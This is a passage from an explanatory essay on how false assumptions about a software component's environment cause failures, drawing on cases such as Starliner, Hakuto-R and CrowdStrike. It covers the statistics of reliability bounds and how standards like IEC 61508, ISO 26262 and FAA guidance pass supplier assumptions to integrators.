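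The joint NASA and Boeing team eventually made 80 recommendations. ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020) lists some of them, including an end-to-end test before every flight with as much real flight hardware as possible, and a review of all software requirements that combine several logical conditions. The timer rule can be read as such a requirement, because the capsule had to read the rocket's clock and do so only after the terminal count had begun. A test of the first condition alone would pass even if the capsule read the clock too early. NASA also committed to reviewing the interface documents to make sure it knew which source was definitive for each piece of data.

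NASA and Boeing withheld the full list of recommendations because it contained proprietary information. According to The Space Review, NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said in 2026 that the investigations into Starliner's 2019 and 2022 flights had "often stopped short" of the direct cause. The published explanation for the timer problem, at least, is specific and fits what the capsule did.

### ispace's Hakuto-R lander, 2023

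The Tokyo company ispace tried to land its first Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. The lander's software estimated the altitude and compared the estimate with measurements from a laser rangefinder. If the two differed by too much, the software treated the sensor as faulty and ignored it from then on. This worked only if the ground under the flight path never rose or fell so steeply that a correct measurement looked like a fault.

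The company changed the landing site after its critical design review in February 2021. It chose Atlas, a crater more than 50 miles (80 km) wide, because it seemed a more interesting destination, according to Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation*. When the lander crossed the crater's rim on its new route, the ground dropped by about 3 km and the measured altitude jumped by the same amount. The reading was correct, as Mehta points out in *Moon Monday #129*, but the software rejected it.

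The lander's own estimate showed it reaching the surface on schedule, at less than 1 metre per second, when it was really about 5 km up. At that speed, the rest of the descent would have taken more than 80 minutes, but the fuel ran out first and the lander fell. The company did not explain in its announcement how a 3 km step led to a 5 km error.

ispace (2023) called the late change of landing site a major contributing factor. Engineers had run numerous landing simulations, but these did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. The filter was a reasonable precaution against a broken sensor, but like the shutdown rule on Ariane 5, it treated an unexpected value as a hardware fault and took working equipment out of use.

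No independent board published findings, so this account rests on the company's own analysis of its flight data. The company responded by changing the software and running a wider range of landing simulations. Its second lander also crashed on the Moon, on 5 June 2025, according to LROC's *ispace Mission 2 SMBC x HAKUTO-R Venture Moon Impact Site*, though a second crash does not by itself mean that the same fault returned.

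### CrowdStrike's update, 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon. The part installed on each Windows computer, the sensor, runs partly in the kernel. A fault in the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike issues new versions of the sensor as ordinary software releases. Between releases, it sends out files of detection rules so that the sensor can recognise new attacks without changes to its code.

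In February 2024 the company added a template for rules about attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The template defined 21 fields, so people and tools wrote and checked rules on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

This caused no trouble for five months because every rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value there. The sensor read one place past the end of its list of 20 memory addresses, treated what it found as a 21st address and tried to read from it. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed. By 29 July, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online.

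CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) shows how several tests missed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, and the stress test used a rule designed to match any value. A program called the Content Validator examined the new rule, but it relied on the same definition of 21 fields and so missed the error. Microsoft's certification tests covered each new version of the sensor with the rule files current at that time, but not with rules sent later.

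CrowdStrike's analysis has six findings, each with at least one remedy. The tool that builds the sensor now compares the number of inputs with the definition, and the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it. Tests have to put a specific value in every field. CrowdStrike also changed the validator, and it now tests every new rule before release and sends it to small groups of computers first. This is again a company's account of its own failure, but it includes the memory contents from a crashed machine, which show 20 valid addresses followed by an invalid one.

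### False from the start, or false after a change

In three cases, the assumption was never true. The orbiter's file was in the wrong unit from the first day the navigators used it, Starliner's software would have read the clock too early on any flight, and Falcon's code never supplied a 21st value. In the other two, the assumption was reasonable when engineers made it and became false when somebody changed how or where the system would operate. Flight 501 is like these two because the unprotected conversion was safe on Ariane 4's trajectory.

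| Case | Assumption | When it was false | Check that would probably have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | The file gives impulse in newton-seconds | From the start | Run the program on a firing of known impulse |
| Patriot | A battery runs for only a few hours at a time | After deployment in fixed positions | Compare actual running times with a stated limit |
| Starliner | The rocket's clock is right when the capsule reads it | From the start | Continue the joint test past the first engine burn |
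| Hakuto-R | Correct altitude readings never jump by kilometres | After the change of landing site | Simulate the new route with its real terrain |
| CrowdStrike | The sensor supplies 21 values | From the start | Count the values automatically |

Checking each interface once, before first use, would have caught all three assumptions that were false from the start. A program can count fields without using their meaning, but the number 2.25 alone doesn't show whether the unit is right, so somebody has to run a case with a known answer. For Starliner, the value would have looked like an ordinary clock reading in the right format, but the capsule took it at the wrong time. An interface specification therefore has to cover when a value is read, as well as its format and units.

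The same check would not have helped with the Patriot or Hakuto-R. The Patriot's clock passed its count to the tracking software as it always had, and Hakuto-R's rangefinder sent correct measurements. An engineer inspecting either connection at delivery would have found nothing that mattered for the planned use. Someone needed to compare the system's limits with its new use later, when the Army decided to leave batteries in place or ispace picked a new crater. As on Ariane 5, they would have needed the limit stated in terms they could check, which were hours for the Patriot and terrain for Hakuto-R.

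The date of a failure does not reliably show which kind of assumption was at fault. Falcon crashed on the day of an update, and CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) states that the sensor expected 20 fields while the update provided 21. The full analysis dates this mismatch to February, although the summary reads as if the update had created it. In the Patriot, by contrast, the rounding error was in the software before the war, and the change in use made it dangerous.

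Some accidents need both kinds of invalid assumption. The wrong unit alone would have misled the orbiter's navigators, but they also expected far fewer thruster firings than occurred, partly because engineers had dropped the daily flip. If the error grew in proportion to the number of firings, then with the expected number the craft would have arrived about 12 to 17 km too low instead of 170 km, and would have survived.

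CrowdStrike's staged release depends less than the other remedies on anyone having identified the assumption in advance. If the first few computers crash, the company can stop before the rest receive the file. This is not possible with a spacecraft that flies only once. The Army did have a similar early warning two weeks before Dhahran, when Israeli recordings showed that the Patriot's error grew as the system ran.

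## Why a good record in one environment says little about another

Several components in these accidents, such as Ariane 4's alignment software and the routines reused from the Therac-20, had good records before they failed. Such a record is evidence of how a component behaves in one environment, and fairly simple mathematics shows how much of that evidence applies in another.

### Failure probability depends on use

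Given the same input and internal state, a program either fails every time or never does. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that it still has a probability of failure because its environment supplies an unpredictable sequence of inputs, and the program fails when one of them triggers a fault.

Engineers call each occasion on which a component has to act a *demand*. An *operational profile* states how often each kind of demand occurs in a particular use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, define the probability of failure on demand as the chance of a wrong output when someone draws an input at random from this profile. Let p(d) be the share of demand d in the profile, and let F be the set of demands that the program handles wrongly. Then the probability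 of failure is

q = the sum of p(d) over every d in F

The program largely determines F, but the environment determines p, so an integrator can change q by moving the same code to a new environment. F can change too, because an output that is harmless in one system may be dangerous in another.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that people speak loosely of a product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. They call it a truism that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others.

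### What a run without failures shows

Suppose that a component has handled n independent demands from one profile without a failure. If its probability of failure is q, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 3,000 demands without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.001 per demand, because a component with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of runs of that length. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

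Engineers used this method to test the computer-based protection system of the Sizewell B power station. They ran 5,000 simulated demands as part of a programme that Britain's nuclear regulator required, according to Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. They wanted to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands, for which 4,600 tests without a failure give 99% confidence.

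Testing cannot support much stronger claims about reliability. Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, or about one failure per 10 billion hours on average. With 10,000 copies on test, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by arguing that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for some period without failure should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failure.

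All these results assume that the environment stays the same, which is the favourable case.

### A failing region that the record never visited

Suppose a controller has handled 3,000 demands in one factory without a failure, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there is 0.001. The controller always fails when two valves close together, but this has never happened in that factory. In a second factory, the valves close together in 20% of demands.

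The controller's failure rate in the second factory is at least 0.2, which is 200 times the old bound. Its chance of handling the first ten demands without failing is at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The old bound was still calculated correctly for the first factory, where the controller's true failure rate could have been zero.

A longer record would not have helped. After three million demands without a failure in the first factory, the upper bound on the controller's failure probability there would have been one in a million, but it would still have failed on a fifth of the demands in the second. Similarly, Ariane 4's record gave no warning of the overflow on Flight 501, because no Ariane 4 trajectory had produced the value that overflowed.

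### When a record does transfer

For every situation, divide its share of the new use, p′(d), by its share of the old use, p(d), and let M be the largest of these ratios. No term in the sum for q can then grow by more than a factor of M, so the new failure rate q′ obeys

q′ ≤ M × q

If a component has handled n demands without failure in its old use, and no situation is more than M times as frequent in the new use, the 95% upper bound on its probability of failure per demand in the new use is about 3M/n. When M is 10, 3,000 demands without failure give a bound of 0.01. Keeping the bound at 0.001, as it was in the old use, would require 30,000.

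If the new use contains a situation that never arose in the old one, the ratio is infinite and the record gives no bound. An integrator may know from studying the new environment that such situations make up at most 20% of the new use. They would then add at most 0.2 to the failure rate, but the record contributes nothing to that limit.

Bishop and Povyakalo work through an example in which engineers run 3,000 clean tests on five classes of demand. One class is rare and receives only six of the tests, or 0.2%. If its share in real use turns out to be 10.2%, M is 51 and the simple formula raises the bound from 0.001 to 0.051. An exact calculation gives 0.040. Only 300 more clean tests of the rare class bring the bound down to 0.0022, and 300 more of every class restore the original 0.001 for any shift of up to ten percentage points in a class's share. Engineers who expect a component to move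 to a new environment can prepare by testing rare situations more often than they occur.

The calculation assumes that the chance of failure within each class stays the same, so its result depends on how engineers draw the classes. If they had treated "the first 40 seconds of flight" as one class, Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 would have had identical profiles and M would have been 1. They could also treat every exact sequence of inputs as its own class. Ladkin and Littlewood note that an operating system is very unlikely to receive the same sequence twice between start-up and shutdown, so almost every class in a new use would be new and no record would transfer. Useful classes lie between these extremes. Engineers can draw them only if they know which differences in the environment affect the component, and that knowledge was missing in most of the accidents.

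Another way to compare two uses is to measure how often each stretch of code runs. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, tried this on a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. He fed it random inputs that were mostly near the middle of their range, mostly near the extremes, or evenly spread. He then calculated how far the upper bound on failures would move if engineers tested the program with one kind of input and operated it with another:

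| Inputs in testing | Inputs in operation | Change in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly middle values | Mostly extreme values | 346 times higher |
| Mostly middle values | Evenly spread | 115 times higher |
| Mostly extreme values | Mostly middle values | 6 times higher |
| Evenly spread | Mostly extreme values | 1.2 times higher |
| Evenly spread | Mostly middle values | 10% lower |

Tests with middle values revealed little about the code that handles readings near the limits, because those values rarely triggered it. The last row shows that a component can also become more reliable in a new environment, if the new use relies more on well-tested parts.

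Bishop's method assumes that a faulty piece of code fails in proportion to how often it runs, whatever values pass through it. He concedes that this assumption is open to challenge. The conversion that failed on Flight 501 had also run on Ariane 4, so comparing how often it ran on the two rockets would not have revealed the problem.

### Disputes over the statistics

Ladkin and Littlewood set a stricter condition than Bishop and Povyakalo. They hold that the old and new profiles must be identical, not just similar. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on and in which the software stops doing its normal job. If this combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software fails repeatedly even though the two profiles match in every other respect.

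The example proves that general similarity is not enough, but because M is infinite here, it doesn't show that every difference makes a good record useless as evidence. Where engineers can show that M is finite and small, the bound of M × q holds even though the profiles differ.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object more fundamentally that these calculations treat a program like a coin, with the same chance of success at every toss. Most programs keep information from one run to the next. If a program increments a 16-bit counter on each run and fails when the counter wraps to zero, it will work 65,535 times and fail on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February could run correctly for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016, then fail on 29 February 2020. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each is equivalent to running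 one copy for a million hours. The Patriot failure at Dhahran supports this doubt, since any number of four-hour deployments would have revealed little about the system's clock after 100 hours.

These are good reasons to distrust a simple count of hours, but some of them can be restated as gaps in the profile. The leap day is an input that the record did not contain. For software that engineers regularly reset, Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything between two resets as a single demand, so a very long run is another kind of demand that the record lacks. This also makes n much smaller, because 100 hours of continuous running count as one demand.

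Salako and Zhao (2022) answer another part of the objection in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They derive conservative bounds that do not require the tests to be independent, by building the assessor's doubts about independence into the calculation. This makes the bounds more trustworthy for the situations the tests covered, but provides no evidence about other situations.

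Standards also differ. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, offers no guidance on predicting software reliability, on the grounds that the available methods were not trustworthy. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts statistical evidence under certain conditions.

### The "proven in use" route

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs, of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. Each level has a range of permitted failure rates. An annex to the standard lists how long a clean record has to be for existing software to qualify, and Ladkin and Littlewood give their own figures. For functions that act only on demand, the numbers at 95% confidence are:

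| Level | Permitted probability of failure on demand | Clean demands, Ladkin and Littlewood | Clean demands, IEC 61508 annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 300 | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

Both columns follow the 3/n rule. Ladkin and Littlewood calculate the record needed to get below the upper limit of each range, while the annex requires a long enough record to reach the lower limit.

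The standard calls a component *proven in use* if its history justifies a given level of safety. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), guidance from an industry group, explains that the component must have a clearly restricted and specified function, and that the manufacturer needs documents showing that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for the level it claims. The experience must also come from one specific configuration and be supported by analysis and testing. The standard itself also requires the earlier conditions of use to be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, and engineers must analyse and test the effect of any difference.

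IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a technical specification on reusing existing software, further limits proven-in-use claims for software to SIL 1 and SIL 2.

Ladkin and Littlewood add that somebody must have noticed and recorded every failure, including those that another event masked. The Therac-20 would not have met this condition, because for years nobody traced its blown fuses to the software. Many suppliers would struggle to meet it too, since they hear only about the failures that customers report and may not know how customers use the product. The 61508 Association therefore describes the proven-in-use route as one for people with close access to the component in its final application. It advises buyers to treat proven-in-use certificates carefully and to challenge the manufacturer and certifier on whether the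 approach was appropriate.

According to Ladkin and Littlewood, assessors often meet developers who want to "put in the numbers" and read off a safety level. In one scenario, a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. According to their table, 30 million hours would be enough for 95% confidence. But the client would also have to show that future inputs will follow the same distribution as those in the logs, and Ladkin and Littlewood do not see how anyone could do this for an operating system.

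### Evidence from less famous projects

The mathematics shows that moving a system to a new environment can make its good record worthless, but we cannot estimate from famous accidents how often this happens in practice.

In 1993, Robyn Lutz published a study of software errors in two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary that shares her paper's title, reports that engineers found 87 safety-related software errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo during integration and system testing. These were errors whose effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Lutz found that they arose most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Both amount to false beliefs about the software's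 surroundings.

Engineers found all 209 errors in Lutz's data before launch, so the data, unlike accident reports, include errors that never caused harm. The data suggest that false assumptions at boundaries are common in complex projects and that integration testing catches many of them, but they come from two spacecraft and do not measure the risk of reuse. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) later reported in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that teams working on systems such as spacecraft continue to discover requirements after deployment, so testing before launch does not find everything.

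Leveson examined several spacecraft accidents that involved software, including Flight 501 and the Mars Climate Orbiter, and found common factors such as reuse without a proper safety analysis, complacency about software, poor specifications and unrealistic tests. She also found that in several accident reports, investigators implicated the software but did not examine how it was developed. Even the known accidents therefore do not reliably show how often reuse played a part.

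Reuse can also go wrong during development, before anyone is in danger. *Architectural Mismatch* (1995), by David Garlan, Robert Allen and John Ockerbloom of Carnegie Mellon University, describes their attempt to build a software design tool from four existing packages. They expected to need six months and one person-year of work, but the first prototype took two years and nearly five person-years, and it was large and slow. They traced most of the trouble to what they called architectural mismatch, meaning conflicts between assumptions that the packages' makers had not written down. For example, several packages were designed to control the program's main loop, which only one of them could do. This was a single project, but the packages were in ordinary use elsewhere, so poor quality does not seem to have caused their problems in combination.

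### Reused code often has fewer defects

Studies of ordinary industrial software give a much more favourable picture of reuse. For their review *Quality, Productivity and Economic Benefits of Software Reuse* (2007), Parastoo Mohagheghi and Reidar Conradi searched for industrial studies published between 1994 and 2005 and found eleven. Five linked systematic reuse to significantly fewer defects for a given amount of code, and three found that developers spent less effort on corrections. In an earlier study of a large telecommunications system at Ericsson, they and their colleagues also found fewer defects per line in reused components than in the rest.

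This evidence has limits, some of which Mohagheghi and Conradi point out. They had only eleven studies and could combine them only by counting how many found results in each direction. All were observational, so the reused components may have been better from the start, because companies chose good ones or took extra care over code that several products would share. Much of the reuse also took place within one company and between similar products, where profiles are likely to overlap and M to be small.

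A defect count is the number of faults people have found in the code, whereas a failure rate depends on how often the environment triggers them. Littlewood and Strigini explain that long service widens this difference because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and developers remove them. The remaining faults are mostly ones that the current environment hardly ever triggers. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

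A mature component may thus have very few faults, but those few tend to appear under conditions that were rare or absent in its old environment. If those conditions are common in a new environment, the component can fail at once despite its excellent defect count. In an environment similar to the old one, it will probably do better than newly written code. The industrial studies and the accidents are therefore compatible.

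### What is known about base rates

Investigators write inquiry reports about accidents, but not about a navigation unit that was moved to a new rocket and worked. A collection of accidents can therefore show how reuse leads to harm, but not how likely reuse is to cause it.

Counting the accidents that involved reused software also doesn't show how risky reuse is. Suppose that 90% of all control systems contain reused code and that 90% of accidents happen in such systems. Systems with reused code would then have accidents at the same rate as other systems, even though most accident reports would mention reuse. To measure the risk, researchers would need to know how many components had moved to new environments, how different those environments were, and how many of the moves led to failures. None of the studies above provides these numbers, so we can't tell from them whether one move in ten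 or one in ten thousand leads to a failure, or whether writing new software would be safer on average.

A component's record of successful moves into new systems is only modest evidence that the next move will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous projects. For someone who started with no opinion about the method, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By the same formula, a component that has moved into ten new systems without trouble has a 1 in 12 chance of failing in the next. Even this figure assumes that the next system resembles the first ten, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure such a resemblance for software. Daniels and Tudor, for instance, call the change from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5 small, although it was large in the one respect that mattered to the alignment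 software.

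## How suppliers of safety components pass their assumptions to integrators

A safety claim carries over to a new environment only if somebody knows which features of that environment affect the component, and in most projects no single company does. According to the 61508 Association, choosing a component for a safety function takes four kinds of knowledge: how the component can fail, what the rest of the safety system does, the conditions where it will operate, and the means available for inspecting, testing and maintaining it. The supplier normally provides the information about failures but has no direct knowledge of the other three. The integrator is responsible for those three but seldom knows the component's design well, so it relies on what the supplier tells it.

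The inquiry into Flight 501 proposed a declaration of limits for each critical device, and several industries have rules with a similar purpose. The rules use different terms and divide the work differently, but under all of them the supplier should write down its assumptions and the integrator should check them against the real system.

### A speed unit moves from a car to a truck

An invented case shows what the two companies need to tell each other. A supplier makes a unit that measures a car's speed. A sensor on one wheel counts the teeth of a ring as they pass, and software turns the count into a speed and sends it to other control units every 20 milliseconds. One of these is an electronic steering lock, which may engage only when the vehicle is standing still. A truck maker now wants the unit for the steering lock of a heavy truck. The supplier's design depends on three assumptions:

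- The integrator has entered the circumference of the tyres, which is between 1.5 and 3.5 metres.
- Every control unit that receives the speed checks the messages for loss and corruption.
- The wheel with the sensor is on the road whenever the vehicle is moving.

The truck's tyres have a circumference of 3.2 metres, which is within the limits, but the truck maker has to remember to change the circumference setting from 2 metres, the value for a car. At 90 km/h (25 metres per second), the wheel turns 25 / 3.2 = 7.8 times a second. If the setting were still 2 metres, the unit would report 7.8 × 2 = 15.6 metres per second, or 56 km/h. The truck maker does change it, and the truck's steering lock checks the messages it receives, as the supplier assumed.

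The assumption about the wheel is false. Many heavy trucks have a lift axle, which the driver can raise when the load is light to reduce fuel use and tyre wear. The truck maker plans to put the sensor on this axle. With the axle up, the wheel stops turning and the unit reports a speed of zero while the truck is travelling at 80 km/h. If the lock then receives a request to engage, it will block the steering, even though the unit is working as designed.

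### The safety manual in IEC 61508

In IEC 61508, a *compliant item* is a component that its supplier claims meets the standard. Every compliant item needs a *safety manual*, in which the supplier specifies how and under what conditions integrators may use it for safety. IEC (2010) sets out the manual's required contents in Annex D of part 2 for hardware and Annex D of part 3 for software. Both annexes are normative, so a supplier cannot claim compliance without following them. The information may be spread over several documents, but it must be available to anyone who may want to use the component in a safety function.

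The table combines a checklist from the 61508 Association with the software requirements in the Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a guide for assessors. The entries for the speed unit are invented.

| Required content | Entry for the speed unit |
|---|---|
| Exact identity and version | Hardware revision 4, software release 2.1 |
| Safety functions and their timing | Sends the vehicle's speed every 20 milliseconds |
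| Failure modes, with a rate for each hardware failure | Reads zero on a moving vehicle; reads above zero on a stationary one |
| Restrictions on use | Only between −40 and 85 °C; no safety function may use the workshop display |
| Configuration | Tyre circumference, 1.5 to 3.5 metres |
| Checks that other equipment must make | Receivers check each message for loss and corruption |
| Design assumptions | The wheel with the sensor is on the road whenever the vehicle moves |
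| Safe state after a detected fault | Sends "speed unknown" |
| Maintenance and testing | Inspect the toothed ring once a year |
| Fault reporting | Whom to tell about failures that may affect safety |

Hardware fails at random, so engineers can estimate its failure rate. The 61508 Association warns that they can predict this rate only to within an order of magnitude, and that quoting two or three decimal places can mislead. It recommends giving a range that covers every environment the manual allows.

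A manual for software needs different information, such as the software's interfaces, the memory and platform it requires, and any known faults or unimplemented requirements. The manual also has to define the competence an integrator needs and the remaining risks the supplier is leaving to them. If the supplier has not considered cybersecurity, it must state this in the manual.

A claim in the supplier's manual, such as that the speed unit never reports zero on a moving vehicle, needs tests or analysis to support it. This evidence may come from the supplier's records or the integrator's own work, but the 61508 Association states that nobody can use software in a safety-related system without evidence to assess. This rule makes the manual's claims more trustworthy, but it does little to reveal assumptions that the manual omits. Thousands of tests on cars would support the claim about zero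 readings without revealing that it holds only while the wheels stay on the road.

Software that existed before the project also needs a safety manual. Its developers may have followed IEC 61508 from the start, or an assessor may accept it because it is proven in use or passes a later examination. For that examination, the integrator must have a full specification of what the software has to do in its new application. The Ariane partners skipped an equivalent step when they left the new trajectory out of the navigation unit's specification.

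### The same failure can be safe or dangerous

A safety manual describes each failure by its effect on the component's output, because the supplier cannot tell which failures are dangerous without knowing the application. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from Germany's association of electrical and electronic manufacturers, analyses a steering lock much like the truck's. A false speed reading of zero while the vehicle is moving is unsafe because the lock could engage, but a false reading above zero while the vehicle is stationary is safe because the lock stays open.

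For another function it can be the other way round. Diesel trucks clean their exhaust filters by burning off soot. Suppose a truck allows this only while it is moving, because the hot exhaust could set fire to dry grass under a parked vehicle. A false reading above zero is now dangerous, whereas a false zero only delays the cleaning. With invented failure rates, the comparison looks like this:

| Failure of the speed unit | Failures per billion hours | Effect on the steering lock | Effect on exhaust cleaning |
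|---|---|---|---|
| Reads zero on a moving vehicle | 100 | Dangerous | Safe |
| Reads above zero on a stationary vehicle | 400 | Safe | Dangerous |

The rate of dangerous failures is 100 per billion hours for the steering lock, 400 for exhaust cleaning, and 500 in a truck that uses the unit for both. The supplier can measure or estimate the two rates in the table, but only the integrator can work out which to count.

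### Safety elements out of context

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Carmakers buy many parts, such as microcontrollers and communication software, from suppliers that sell the same product to several customers. The standard lets a supplier develop such a part for safety use before knowing the final system, as a *safety element out of context*.

The supplier has to assume the missing context. In the component's safety manual, it records *assumed safety requirements*, what it expects a vehicle to need from the component, and *assumptions of use*, conditions that the integrator must meet. The supplier then produces a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the component fulfils the assumed requirements. ZVEI stresses that integrators can rely on the safety case only if the assumed environment matches their own system.

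ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. According to the standard's guidelines, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often people are in the situation where it could happen, and whether they could control the outcome. All three can change when a component moves from a car to a truck, so the truck maker needs its own assessment.

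ZVEI sets out what the integrator has to do. For the speed unit, the steps would go as follows:

1. The truck maker compares the assumed safety requirements with those it has derived for the truck. The supplier assumed that the unit must never report zero on a moving vehicle and developed it to ASIL D. The truck's steering lock needs the same, and no higher level exists, so they match.
2. It checks the assumptions of use. The tyre setting and the message checks are in order, but the sensor's wheel can leave the road.
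3. It decides what to do about the mismatch. Either the unit is unsuitable, or the truck maker has to add safety measures.
4. It finds other ways to meet any safety requirements that the unit does not cover. If the truck's tail lift must stay locked until the truck has stood still for ten seconds, the truck maker has to develop that timer itself.
5. It follows the manual's instructions and justifies any departure from them.

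The truck maker could make the assumption true by mounting the sensor on an axle that always stays down. If there were no room, it could add a second speed sensor on the gearbox and let the lock engage only when both read zero. The second sensor would have to be reliable enough to meet the same safety requirement, and it would have its own assumptions. For example, a gearbox sensor may measure a shaft that turns only when the driven wheels do, and those wheels can lock up during braking on ice.

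General checks for bad data would not have solved the problem. In ZVEI's steering-lock example, the engineers require the software to forward a speed of zero only if the message passes checks for missing and corrupted data. These checks would accept the reading from the raised wheel, because the message arrives intact and the wheel really has stopped. ZVEI also suggests plausibility checks, such as flagging a zero that arrives 20 milliseconds after a reading of 100 km/h. Such a check would miss the fault if the driver raised the axle before setting off, because the speed would read zero from the start.

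The matching steps work only for assumptions that the supplier wrote down, and a company that has always worked on cars might never consider a wheel being off the ground. The integrator can still find the problem by starting from the output. ZVEI recommends going through each signal with guide words from ISO 26262, such as "too low", "too late" and "stuck-at", and asking what would happen and what could cause it. An engineer who asks what could make the speed read zero on a moving truck has a fair chance of thinking of the lift axle, even if the manual doesn't mention it.

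The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has no specific requirements for managing development across several companies. ISO explains that ISO 26262 adds them, including a *development interface agreement* between customer and supplier. But a supplier that works out of context may not yet have a customer to agree on assumptions with, so it has to state them in the safety manual instead.

### Functions that the new system does not need

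A component made for many customers usually does more than any one of them wants. Suppose the speed unit can also estimate speed from satellite signals, a feature the truck maker doesn't need. The supplier has tested this feature, but for the truck maker it is extra software that could interfere with the functions the truck does use, as the alignment function did on Ariane 5.

ISO 26262 accepts unneeded functions if the integrator can make sure that they stay inactive. ZVEI lists several ways to do this:

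- monitor the order in which the program's parts run
- confirm that the application calls only the functions it needs, with correct parameters
- let the compiler leave out code that nothing uses
- measure during testing which of the component's functions the application calls

Removing the code creates a special version for one customer, so experience with the standard version no longer fully applies and the supplier has another variant to maintain. ZVEI therefore expects the integrator to argue that the benefits of the standard component outweigh those of a tailored one. For software that an assessor has examined after the fact, the 61508 Association accepts removing the code, but also disabling it, separating it from the safety functions, or showing through extensive tests that it does not interfere.

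### Application conditions on the railways

European railway standards use the term *safety-related application conditions* for what the car industry calls assumptions of use. *Safety-Related Application Conditions* (Bitsch, Feucht and Gough, 2009) defines them as demands that people must observe when they use a safety-related system or part of one. *Safety-related Application Conditions* (Bitsch and Gough, 2012) explains that these conditions have become more important because railways increasingly assemble signalling from different suppliers' modules, and so need clear boundaries between each supplier's responsibility for safety.

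CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), the new edition of the European standard EN 50129, includes a section on managing these conditions and an example template for recording them. It replaces the 2018 edition, and countries have until May 2029 to withdraw conflicting national standards. One of its aims is *cross-acceptance*, where a railway in one country accepts a safety approval from another. This applies to generic products and generic applications, but not to specific applications. A railway that buys an approved signalling computer can therefore avoid reassessing the computer, but it still has to show that its own installation is safe.

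Bitsch, Feucht and Gough warn that application conditions can easily cause difficulties. One plausible reason is that there can be so many of them. An integrator that combines 20 modules with 50 conditions each has 1,000 conditions to check, and some may conflict. Some conditions may also end up as rules for staff because no device can enforce them. For example, a truck maker could keep the sensor on the lift axle and tell drivers never to raise the axle, but safety would then depend on every driver remembering.

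### Reusable software in aircraft

The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (AC 20-148, 2004) gives voluntary guidance on reusing software in aircraft, and the FAA still lists it as active. It refers to DO-178B, later replaced by DO-178C, which sets objectives that developers must meet and document.

For each objective, the supplier claims full, partial or no credit and lists its assumptions, its evidence and the work that remains for the integrator. Full credit means that the supplier's evidence is enough without further work by the integrator. If any work remains, the credit is at most partial, even if the supplier has described that work in detail. An integrator that does not satisfy an assumption behind an objective gets no credit for that objective.

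The supplier of an aircraft version of the speed unit might earn full credit for following its software coding standard. It normally could not complete the timing and memory analysis or the tests on the final hardware, because these depend on the aircraft's computer. The supplier would also have to analyse any software behaviour that could harm the user's system, and submit a short data sheet listing the software's functions, limitations, assumptions and open problem reports.

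The FAA accepts a reusable component only as part of a real project. After certifying a product that contains the component, it writes an acceptance letter that other projects can use. If the component is unchanged, stays within the limits in the letter and raises no new concerns, the FAA does not have to review the component's data again. This acceptance is not approval for other projects, so each new integrator still has to confirm the supplier's assumptions and evaluate safety, installation and performance in its own aircraft.

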